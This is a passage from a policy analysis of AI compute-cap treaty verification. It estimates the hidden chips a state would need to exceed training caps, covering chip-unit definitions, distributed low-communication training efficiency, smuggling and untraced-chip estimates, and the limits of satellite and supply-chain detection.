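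At that rate, the 28 racks needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in one year are less than a day's shipments. Park reports that Nvidia and Foxconn plan to sell shipping containers with seven racks already installed, so four containers would hold enough racks for the run. But these racks need liquid cooling and a strong power supply, and most go to large cloud companies that keep careful records.

A state under American export controls would probably have Ascends, H20s and some H100s. The worked example would take more than 53,000 H20s, and analysts cited by Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million in 2024. A state that hosts large commercial data centers could divert Blackwells (the generation that includes the GB200) or Rubins, and would need far fewer chips and less power than with H100s.

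For a treaty that began in 2027, it is reasonable to assume as the central case that the hidden chips would be a mixture of H100s and Blackwells, because these are numerous, widely dispersed and new enough to last through a two-year run. The tolerance for missing chips should still be safe against Rubins, since a single missing rack of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days, even with 16-bit arithmetic.

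### The unit for a tolerance

No single number of chips would be the right tolerance for every type of chip, though a chip count would be easy to check against serial numbers. In the worked example, it would take 25,400 missing A100s to break the cap, but only 450 missing Rubins training in 8-bit.

Measuring H100e by 16-bit speed removes the difference between chip generations only if violators train in 16-bit. The 450 Rubins are worth about 1,800 H100e by that measure, so a tolerance just below 8,000 H100e would be more than four times too high. The same flaw would weaken the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty if the treaty defined H100e by 16-bit speed, because three Rubins would count as 12 H100e and escape monitoring. Those three Rubins could reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 months by training in 8-bit, whereas sixteen H100s training in 16-bit would need five years.

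If the unit is based on 8-bit speed, as in Epoch AI's sales data, a Rubin counts as 8.8 H100e instead of 4. The treaty also has to specify whether that speed is for integers or floating-point numbers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists Rubin's 8-bit integer speed as 0.25 × 10^15 operations a second, one-seventieth of its 8-bit floating-point speed. If the unit were based on 8-bit integer speed, a Rubin would count as an eighth of an H100.

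The simplest solution is to rate each chip by its peak FLOP/s in the fastest format in which anyone has trained a good model. The dangerous amount in the worked example is then 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s for every row and format in the table, equal to 25,400 A100s, 4,000 H100s or 450 Rubins. This rating suits a cap that counts every operation in full. It somewhat overstates the performance of the newest chips, which rarely reach 40% of their peak in short formats, but this makes the tolerance stricter.

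A technical body would have to decide when a number format counts as usable for pretraining. On present evidence, it should accept 8-bit for every cap, and 4-bit at least for caps near 10^24 FLOP. Each time it accepted a faster format, the estimated training compute of hidden chips would rise, so inspectors would need records detailed enough to redo the estimates.

The inventory should therefore list each chip's model, serial number, memory and links, while the tolerance is in FLOP/s. A separate memory limit is useful for deciding which small clusters to register. But inspectors shouldn't excuse a stock of fast chips because it seems short of memory or has slow links, since its owner can train a smaller model or buy better cables.

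## The cost of splitting a run across sites

A state may scatter its hidden chips over several sites, and connections between distant sites are far slower than those inside a data center. The chip formula accounts for the resulting loss with a dispersal efficiency, E. Experiments support an E of about 0.75 for eight well-equipped sites. For a hundred or more small sites, estimates range from 0.4 to 0.95, and E can fall much lower if each site is short of memory.

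### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, each server processes part of a batch of text and computes a gradient, or proposed change, for every parameter. The servers average their gradients and adjust the parameters before starting the next batch, so that all copies of the model stay identical. Since there is one gradient for every parameter, the servers exchange about as much data after each batch as the model itself contains.

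Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated how fast the links between data centers would have to be. For a model with 405 billion parameters, ordinary training would need 127 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy half the time. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years, because a full run has about 235,000 exchanges and each would take about eight days.

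Companies with very large data centers can connect them with dedicated fiber-optic lines. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes an illustrative run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Smaller sites on ordinary internet connections have to exchange less data.

### Training with fewer exchanges

The simplest way to do so is to exchange less often. In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent is the basic procedure for adjusting parameters), each site trains its own copy of the model for many batches before the sites average their copies. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers adapted this idea to language models and named their version DiLoCo, for Distributed Low-Communication training. With M sites, one round works as follows:

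1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, where a step means processing one batch and adjusting the parameters. Site m ends with the parameters θ_m.
3. Each site calculates its net change, Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
4. The sites average their changes: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. Every site uses Δ to update the shared parameters, and the next round begins.

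In plain local SGD, the new parameters are θ − Δ, which is the average of the copies. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as a gradient and adds momentum, so each update carries over part of the previous ones. This produces a much better model than plain averaging.

The sites exchange data once every H steps instead of every step, which cuts the total data exchanged by a factor of H. For the 405-billion-parameter model, Charles and colleagues found that keeping the chips busy half the time required a link of 127 gigabits per second when the sites exchanged data every step, and 2 gigabits per second when they exchanged it every 100 steps.

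The copies drift apart between exchanges because each learns from different text. Where their changes conflict, averaging cancels some of what they learned. DiLoCo can beat ordinary training when there are few sites, according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), but it gets less out of the same compute as the number of sites or the gap between exchanges grows.

### The data exchanged for one model

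The largest well-documented run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of thumb. Up to 20 sites took part at a time, with an average of 16.9. Each site had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and an internet connection, and the sites exchanged their changes to the model every 30 steps, or about every 20 minutes.

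At 32 bits per parameter, a full set of changes is 291 gigabytes. The developers compressed it by sending only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096 and saving the rest to add to later updates. Each change they sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. Sending one change in 64 at 14 bits each reduced the update to 2 gigabytes, about 1/146 the size of the full set.

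| Method | Data each site sends per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average upload speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 291 GB | 40 seconds | 58 gigabits per second |
| Exchange every 30 steps | 291 GB | 20 minutes | 1.9 gigabits per second |
| Exchange every 30 steps, compressed | 2 GB | 20 minutes | 13 megabits per second |

Each site also has to download the other sites' updates, up to 38 gigabytes per round.

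Lidin and colleagues measured an average pause of 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time. The pause seems too short for the connection speeds they give, which are at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes would take 145 seconds and downloading 38 gigabytes would take ten minutes. The 94.5% is therefore better evidence of what a well-run project can achieve in general than of what it can achieve at those speeds. An earlier run over the internet, INTELLECT-1, used less compression and spent 82% of its time training.

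Newer versions of DiLoCo lose even less time. The sites exchange one part of the model at a time while the chips keep training, which can avoid most of the delay.

### What splitting does to the model

A split run loses time to exchanges and may also learn less from each operation. To measure the second effect, Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained each size in the ordinary way and with one, two, four and eight DiLoCo copies, with changes exchanged every 30 steps. All versions of a model saw the same amount of text, and the researchers searched for the best settings for each version. They then used the trends they found to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to four copies.

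They compared the models by their prediction error on new text. Converting a difference in error into a value of E requires knowing how much compute it takes to reduce the error. In their ordinary runs, error was proportional to parameters^(−0.0953). They used about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters, and error was proportional to compute^(−0.0477). If splitting a run multiplies the error by r, the result is as good as that of an ordinary run with a fraction

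E = r^(−1/0.0477) = r^(−21)

of the compute. For example, eight copies of the model with 2.4 billion parameters ended with an error 1.07% higher than ordinary training, so E = 1.0107^(−21) = 0.80. The table gives the same conversion for other runs, leaving out time lost to exchanges.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 335 million | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
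| 2.4 billion | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 billion | 1.04 | 0.94 | – |

More copies make training less efficient, but efficiency falls much less for larger models. DiLoCo's momentum step helps even with a single copy, so a developer could get the same benefit at one site. Values of E above 1 therefore do not mean that splitting a run is an advantage. Measured against DiLoCo at one site, E for eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model is 0.74 instead of 0.80.

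The conversion slightly overstates E for the largest model, because error falls more slowly with compute at that size. The slope between the models with 4 and 10 billion parameters gives an E of 0.92 for four copies, instead of 0.94.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), a Google team that included several of the same researchers, have since tested eight copies on a larger model. Their method, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, lets each group of chips keep training when another breaks down, while a central program merges whatever updates arrive. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on standard tests as ordinarily trained ones. The team also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups, and increasing the number of groups to 16 for half of the computation did not lower its scores. But test scores are a coarser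 measure than prediction error, and a loss of 10 or 20% of the compute would probably not show up in them.

The method also tolerates chip failures well. In the team's simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, eight separate groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue with fewer chips. This advantage would matter little to a covert run with only a few hundred chips.

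Covenant-72B shows that the method works outside a laboratory, but not how much efficiency it loses. The model averages 69.6% across seven standard tests. LLM360 K2, trained at one site with about 15% more compute, averages 69.3%, and Meta's Llama 2 70B, with about 75% more, averages 71.3%. But nobody trained the same model at a single site for comparison, and the three developers used different training text, so better text could make up for a substantial loss from splitting.

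### How far the evidence is from the caps

| Run | Most copies or sites | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase needed to reach 10^24 | To reach 10^25 | To reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, 10 billion parameters | 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 83 times | 830 times | 83,000 times |
| Douillard and colleagues, 5 billion parameters | 8 | 3 × 10^22 | 33 times | 330 times | 33,000 times |
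| INTELLECT-1 | 14 | 6 × 10^22 | 17 times | 170 times | 17,000 times |
| Covenant-72B | 20 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2 times | 21 times | 2,100 times |

A run using twice as much compute as Covenant-72B would reach the lowest cap, so that cap requires little extrapolation. A run at 10^25 FLOP would need about 20 times as much compute as anyone has documented for this kind of training. At 10^27 FLOP, a developer would be training a model with trillions of parameters, possibly at hundreds of sites, and no experiment comes close to that.

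The open runs are small mainly because the groups behind them have few chips. Epoch AI found that the largest open runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the leading companies' runs. If the 20-fold growth continued, open runs would pass 10^24 FLOP about three months after Covenant-72B and 10^25 after a year. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers could gather enough chips to catch up with the leading companies this decade, but it does not expect slow links to be the obstacle. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had a peak speed of 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A state with its own stock of chips would not depend on volunteers, so the size of the open runs does not show how large a covert run could be.

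### Why more sites lower E

No published comparison has used more than eight copies for a whole run, so estimates for larger numbers are extrapolations. Epoch AI reads the results of Charles and colleagues as a 1.5-fold loss of compute when going from one site to eight. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then

E = M^(−0.195),

which gives 0.67 for eight sites, 0.41 for 100 and 0.17 for 10,000.

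Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates a much smaller loss using a modified version of Rahman's simulator, but acknowledges that the loss at the scale of the largest runs is unknown. For a run of 10^26 FLOP at sites of 16 H100e each, Parshall's figures imply an E of about 0.95 if every site has enough memory. That run would need more than a hundred sites, for which Epoch AI's rule gives an E of about 0.4.

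Epoch AI's rule bases the penalty only on the number of sites, although the experiments show that larger models lose less. Parshall applies the penalty only to the part of the prediction error that more training could remove, which makes the penalty smaller. The experimental trend supports Parshall's estimate for large models, but it comes from at most eight copies. The loss could grow faster with hundreds of copies, so both figures should stay in the range until someone tests this.

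### Why less memory lowers E

In DiLoCo, every site has to hold a complete copy of the model. Training commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory can hold about 80 billion parameters. The compute-optimal model for 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion, which is only slightly over the limit, so the restriction hardly matters there. The compute-optimal models for 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP have about 290 billion, 910 billion and 2.9 trillion parameters, and are much too large to fit.

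A developer could still train a smaller model on more text, but each extra trillion tokens improves it less than the last, and eventually no amount of text would make it as good as the large model. Parshall's estimates for sites of 16 H100e show how quickly efficiency falls as a result.

| Compute that an ordinary run would take | E with enough memory | E with 1,280 GB per site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 1 | 0.87 |
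| 10^26 FLOP | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.94 | 0.04 |

If each site had eight times the chips and memory, E at 10^27 FLOP would be about 0.8. Small sites are therefore inefficient at the highest cap mainly because each has little memory, rather than because there are many of them.

### Values for the estimate

The right value of E depends on whether inspectors care about the cap itself or the quality of the model. A cap counts operations whether or not they improve the model. If the chips at scattered sites spend 95% of their time training, they perform 95% of the operations they would perform at one site. E is therefore about 0.95 for judging whether a run breaks the cap, even if the copies learn inefficiently or are too small for the compute spent on them. The lower values are for estimating how many chips a state would need to get a model as good as one trained at a single site with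 compute equal to the cap.

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Only time lost to exchanges counts | Eight sites with enough memory | A hundred small sites, at Epoch AI's rate of loss |
| E | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| H100e for 10^25 FLOP in a year | 840 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

The middle value is 0.80, the figure for eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model, multiplied by 94.5%, the share of time that Covenant-72B's chips spent training. A tolerance for missing chips should use the high value, or 1, since inspectors can't be sure that a violator has split its run. Splitting a run at most doubles or triples the number of chips a state needs, except where memory is short, so scattered chips deserve nearly as much attention as chips in one building.

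### A second limit on memory

MIRI's draft treaty originally required owners to register clusters with a computing speed above 16 H100e. MIRI's researchers found through modeling that a developer could exceed the lowest proposed cap using only clusters below that limit, despite the draft's ban on joining them.

As a remedy, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a second limit, which would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a model as large as the leading companies' on unregistered hardware, and that the training would need five times as many sites.

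The number of sites rises more than the cost because fewer chips fit under the limit at each site. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H20, have a lot of memory for their speed. Under the speed limit alone, an owner could keep about 100 H20s unregistered, with about 10 terabytes of memory in total. The memory limit reduces the number of unregistered H20s to 13.

The new limit helps more against larger runs. By Parshall's figures, it raises the number of 16-H100e sites needed by about 15% at 10^25 FLOP, but more than doubles it at 10^26 and multiplies it by 26 at 10^27. At MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the best model is only slightly too large for the memory allowed, so the limit does little to prevent a run that just exceeds the cap. It is more useful against a state that wants to go far beyond the cap and match the leading models.

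The limit also depends on each site having to hold a whole copy of the model. In another family of methods, each site holds only some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis has compressed these results up to 100-fold and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. MIRI's simulator allows for such methods, but nobody has shown how efficient they are for models ten or a hundred times as large. If they work well at that size, a memory limit per site will raise the cost of a covert run by less than MIRI estimates.

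## How much hardware could go uncounted

Nobody has measured how many chips a state could keep out of a treaty's inventory. The three closest published estimates cover different groups of chips: those whose owners outside analysts can't name, those that smugglers have taken to China, and those that a government could set aside if it prepared for a treaty in advance. The figures range from about 50,000 to almost 3 million H100e, depending on the estimate and the date. Even the lowest is several hundred times the 80 H100e that could reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a year.

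Satellites can probably find a site with more than about 10,000 H100e if nobody is trying to hide it, but the evidence for that threshold comes from one small study.

### The world's chips and their owners

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million chips, but the figure is actually in H100 equivalents (H100e). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google has the capacity of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total must be about 20 million H100e. That total is for the end of 2025 and is a third higher than the 15 million that Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026.

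The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the world had a little over 30 million H100e in mid-2026 and will have about 50 million by the end of the year. Chip sales point to a similar total. Nvidia's 2026 sales amount to an estimated 23 million H100e, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped another 3 million in the second and third quarters. These totals are based on the chips' 8-bit speed, which raises the count for Rubins but makes little difference for chips sold through 2025.

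Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million (78%) of the 20.2 million H100e to named companies, mostly large American cloud companies. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, and 3.36 million to everyone else, including smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The million is a rough guess, since they don't calculate it.

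Epoch AI estimated each manufacturer's sales and divided them among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and spending on data centers, rather than tracking individual chips. For example, Nvidia told investors that its five largest cloud customers brought in a little over half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI uses such statements to infer how many chips those customers have. The results show who probably owns the chips, but *AI Chip Owners* explains that they don't show where the chips are or who uses them. Epoch AI's separate catalog of large data centers covers sites with only 15% of the world total.

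The statistical errors are also larger than the amounts that matter to inspectors. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's own chips runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, and that 1.4 million range is larger than Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for all the unaccounted chips in the world. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller chipmakers and doesn't subtract retired chips. Some of the chips in its total are still on their way to a data center, because manufacturers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler.

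Chips can also go missing when their owner is known. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to a news investigation that Epoch AI cites. The million is therefore not a firm upper limit, although Koopmanschap and Barten use it as an approximate one.

If the unaccounted share has stayed at about 5%, the unaccounted total will have grown from one million to 2.5 million by the end of 2026. But the share may be falling, because large companies keep better records than small ones and own a growing part of the world's capacity. The five largest American owners had 63% of it in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

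### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and more than a third of China's. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from a legitimate supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from the diversions and once from the sales.

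The supply-side estimate starts with indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025. These cases involve about 157,000 chips with a combined capacity of 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for 89% of that capacity. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. The other is the gap in Megaspeed's stock, about 111,000 H100e. Many of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of the hardware in China.

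Epoch AI then guessed that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggled compute, partly because the detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are around 25% and 33%, but it allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Dividing 282,000 by a quarter would give 1.1 million H100e. The model's median is only 530,000, mainly because Epoch AI discounts the allegations, allowing, for instance, for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

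The estimate from the buyers' end multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 sellers and *The New York Times* found nearly 100. Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 sellers each handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips that year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. For example, 75 sellers averaging 2,000 chips each would handle 150,000 a year, implying about 180,000 smuggled chips in total. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

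Epoch AI combined the two by averaging random draws from both distributions, with more weight on the one from the supply end. The combined median is still closer to the higher estimate because both distributions have long upper tails that raise the average.

Other analysts reached similar totals. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its count of sellers. It is also easy to confuse the units. Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e correspond to about 466,000 physical chips, which is close to the estimate of more than 450,000 chips cited by Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

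Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100e. Trade records can differ for innocent reasons, but the gap suggests that a large part of Epoch AI's total could have come through Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate how many chips smugglers divert.

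Customs records also give a rough check on the total. In October 2026, Epoch AI used them to estimate that about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China's share is about 18% by number of chips, because many of its chips are slower models. Epoch AI's ownership data, which leaves out smuggled chips, gives China 5.5% of capacity. Adding the 3% that smugglers brought in makes nearly 9%, which is close to the 10% estimate from customs records. The match could be a coincidence, since the two datasets cover different periods and use different methods.

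Epoch AI estimates that smuggling rose from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, staying between 3 and 4% of the capacity added worldwide each year. The same share of 2026 sales would be about another million H100e. But Epoch AI does not forecast this, because the United States has since loosened its restrictions, at least on paper, and investigators have disrupted several large operations.

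### What a prepared government could set aside

Smuggling figures show what many separate buyers obtained for commercial use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, asked how much a single government could gather for a secret program. In its scenario *Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to track all AI chips and move them to data centers that both countries can audit. In the scenario, China prepares to cheat by diverting chips for a year before the agreement starts.

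The project estimates that, if both governments act competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity this way (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A year of preparation is enough to matter because most of the world's stock is new. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, 62% of it is less than a year old.

People discussing the scenario have used several other figures for the hidden chips, and these figures are easy to mix up. The table converts them using the scenario's world stock of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

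| Figure | What it describes | Share of world stock | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1.4% | The project's 80% interval for what China could divert | 0.1–1.4% | 200,000–2.8 million |
| 1.5 million H100e | The median estimate, before accounting for detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| 1.5% | The share left over if inspectors track 98.5% of chips | 1.5% | 3 million |
| 500,000 H100e | What the secret program has in one branch of the story | 0.25% | 500,000 |

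The 1.5% comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Alexander treats it as the most China could hide, so it is probably the top of the project's interval, slightly rounded up. Both this figure and the median contain the number 1.5, but the 1.5% is twice the median. The median is what China could collect, with no deduction for the chance that someone later discovers the program. The 500,000 H100e is an assumption for the plot, not a separate forecast.

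Alexander explains why the project expects inspectors to find nearly everything else. Most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Those records are probably better evidence than the public sources Epoch AI uses. But Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so its records may name only an intermediary. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases also began with legitimate sales. The project says its members had different intuitions about covert programs and that its uncertainty is still substantial.

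The same percentages give smaller amounts for a treaty that starts sooner. With a world stock of 50 million H100e at the start of 2027, a prepared state could set aside 50,000 to 700,000. The smuggling estimate is higher as a share of the stock. Even its lower end, 290,000 H100e, was 1.4% of the world's capacity in 2025. The two estimates are compatible because *Plan A* assumes much stricter American enforcement and counts only what one program could collect without exposing itself.

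### Smuggled, untraced and hidden chips

A chip is smuggled if someone moved it across a border in violation of export rules. It is untraced if outside analysts can't tell who owns it. It is hidden if a state deliberately leaves it out of the declaration a treaty requires. A chip can be any one of these alone or all three at once.

| Example | Smuggled | Untraced | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A European university buys an H100 legally, and its government declares it | No | Yes | No |
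| A Chinese cloud company buys a smuggled Nvidia B200, and China declares it | Yes | Until China declares it | No |
| China leaves a Huawei chip made at home out of its declaration | No | No, Epoch AI counts it under China | Yes |
| The United States leaves out a chip that belongs to a known American company | No | No | Yes |

The examples show why neither of Epoch AI's totals measures hidden chips. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so owners of smuggled chips have no obvious reason to hide them from their government, which could declare them under a treaty. Most untraced chips probably belong to universities, small cloud companies and other ordinary buyers. A state could also hide chips that it bought openly or made itself, which appear in neither total.

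Adding the estimates would also count some chips twice. Nvidia recorded the smuggled chips as sales when it shipped them, so they are already in the world total. Many are probably among the 3.36 million H100e that Epoch AI assigns to other owners.

Of the three estimates, only the one in *Plan A* tries to measure how many chips a state could hide from treaty inspectors. It also has the least data behind it, since no state has yet tried to evade a chip treaty. The smuggling estimate is useful mainly as evidence of what people have already done. Smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips past American controls, so inspectors can't dismiss a hidden stock of that size as unrealistic.

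### How large a site outsiders can find

A state that leaves chips off its declaration must still house them, and inspectors could look for the buildings. The largest are obvious. Meta's planned Hyperion data center, for instance, will have a capacity of about one gigawatt and cover an area almost the size of Manhattan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A million H100e at one site would need about as much power. Smaller sites are the difficulty, because the world's chip supply limits how many chips a state can have but not how many sites it can spread them across.

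Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit for satellite detection mostly on cooling equipment, which looks more ordinary as the site gets smaller.

| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
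| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A building of about 2,000 square meters can hold 10,000 H100e. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is unusual. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100e does not stand out.

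The measured evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from one piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's program for classifying satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that it can't recognize small sites. A program that could recognize half of them would miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

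Finding data centers across a whole country is also different from recognizing one in an image. Epoch AI usually starts its searches with news, permits and company documents, then checks the sites on satellite images. Free images are frequent but blurry, and show when builders clear land and put up roofs. Sharper images show the type and number of cooling units, from which Epoch AI estimates a site's power. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that it will miss some obscure sites and that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. It also says that a site's actual cooling capacity can be twice or half what Epoch AI estimates.

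A 100 MW site with H100s has about 70,000 H100e. Public researchers with limited time may therefore overlook sites well above the 10,000 H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten consider detectable. Their limit could still hold, because a treaty inspectorate could search systematically and compare every suspicious building with the state's declaration. But nobody has tested how well such a search would work across a large country.

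Electricity records could help if utilities cooperated, because a data center draws nearly constant power, unlike most offices and shops. Many other users also have steady demand, including chemical plants, paper mills and at least 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Investigators looking for 10 MW sites would have a manageable list to check, but a 0.1 MW site would be one of millions of similar electricity customers.

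All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state actively concealed a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, nobody could fully rule out its existence, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. This range is their judgment, and they list it among the most uncertain parts of their analysis. Informants and intercepted communications might reveal a program that satellites miss. The AI Futures Project thinks that a program with 500,000 H100e would very likely be detected.

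### New chips and secret factories

Finding existing chips is a one-time task if inspectors can keep every new chip in the inventory. The narrow supply chain should help. TSMC manufactures almost all the processors and does most of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

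Inspectors could also compare the parts used to make chips with the number of finished chips. Public data already allows a crude version of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database of how much processor material, packaging and memory the leading chip designers use each quarter. If the parts were enough for many more chips than the designers had declared, inspectors would know to investigate.

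The balance would never be perfect, because the share of defective chips varies. Production is now so large that small errors matter. Manufacturers are on course to add about 30 million H100e in 2026, so an error of 1% would be 300,000 H100e, nearly half of what smugglers are thought to have taken to China through 2025. Inspectors would have to count the defective chips as well as the good ones, and serial numbers solve the counting problem only for finished chips.

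Koopmanschap and Barten think building a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today or in the next few years. The factory would have to be very large and complex, and it would need machines and memory from suppliers that inspectors could watch. They add that a treaty could halt all production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track.

A low compute cap weakens this argument somewhat, since a violator might need only a small number of slower chips, which a simpler factory could make. But that factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data center that used its chips. Secret factories would therefore become a serious concern only after inspectors could no longer find hidden data centers.

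Known factories are a more immediate problem. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by advertised speed, so China already makes a large share of its own chips. Records from TSMC and Nvidia would not cover chips made entirely in China, so a treaty would need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. In *Plan A*, American and Chinese auditors work in the chip factories and check that all new chips go to monitored data centers.

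If production controls worked from the first day of a treaty, the hidden stock would not grow, and it would shrink as chips failed. Each year negotiators took to reach an agreement would make the starting stock larger. At the present rate of growth, a state that set aside 1% of the world's capacity would have about 500,000 H100e if the treaty began at the end of 2026, and about 1.4 million if it began a year later.

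## Combining the assumptions and setting a tolerance

Putting the range for each input into the chip formula, N = C × k / (P × U × E × T), implies that a state would need between 38 and 5,300 hidden H100e to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand times as many to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP. These figures are a new calculation, since no published source combines the inputs this way, and they are only as reliable as the rough ranges used.

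### Three cases

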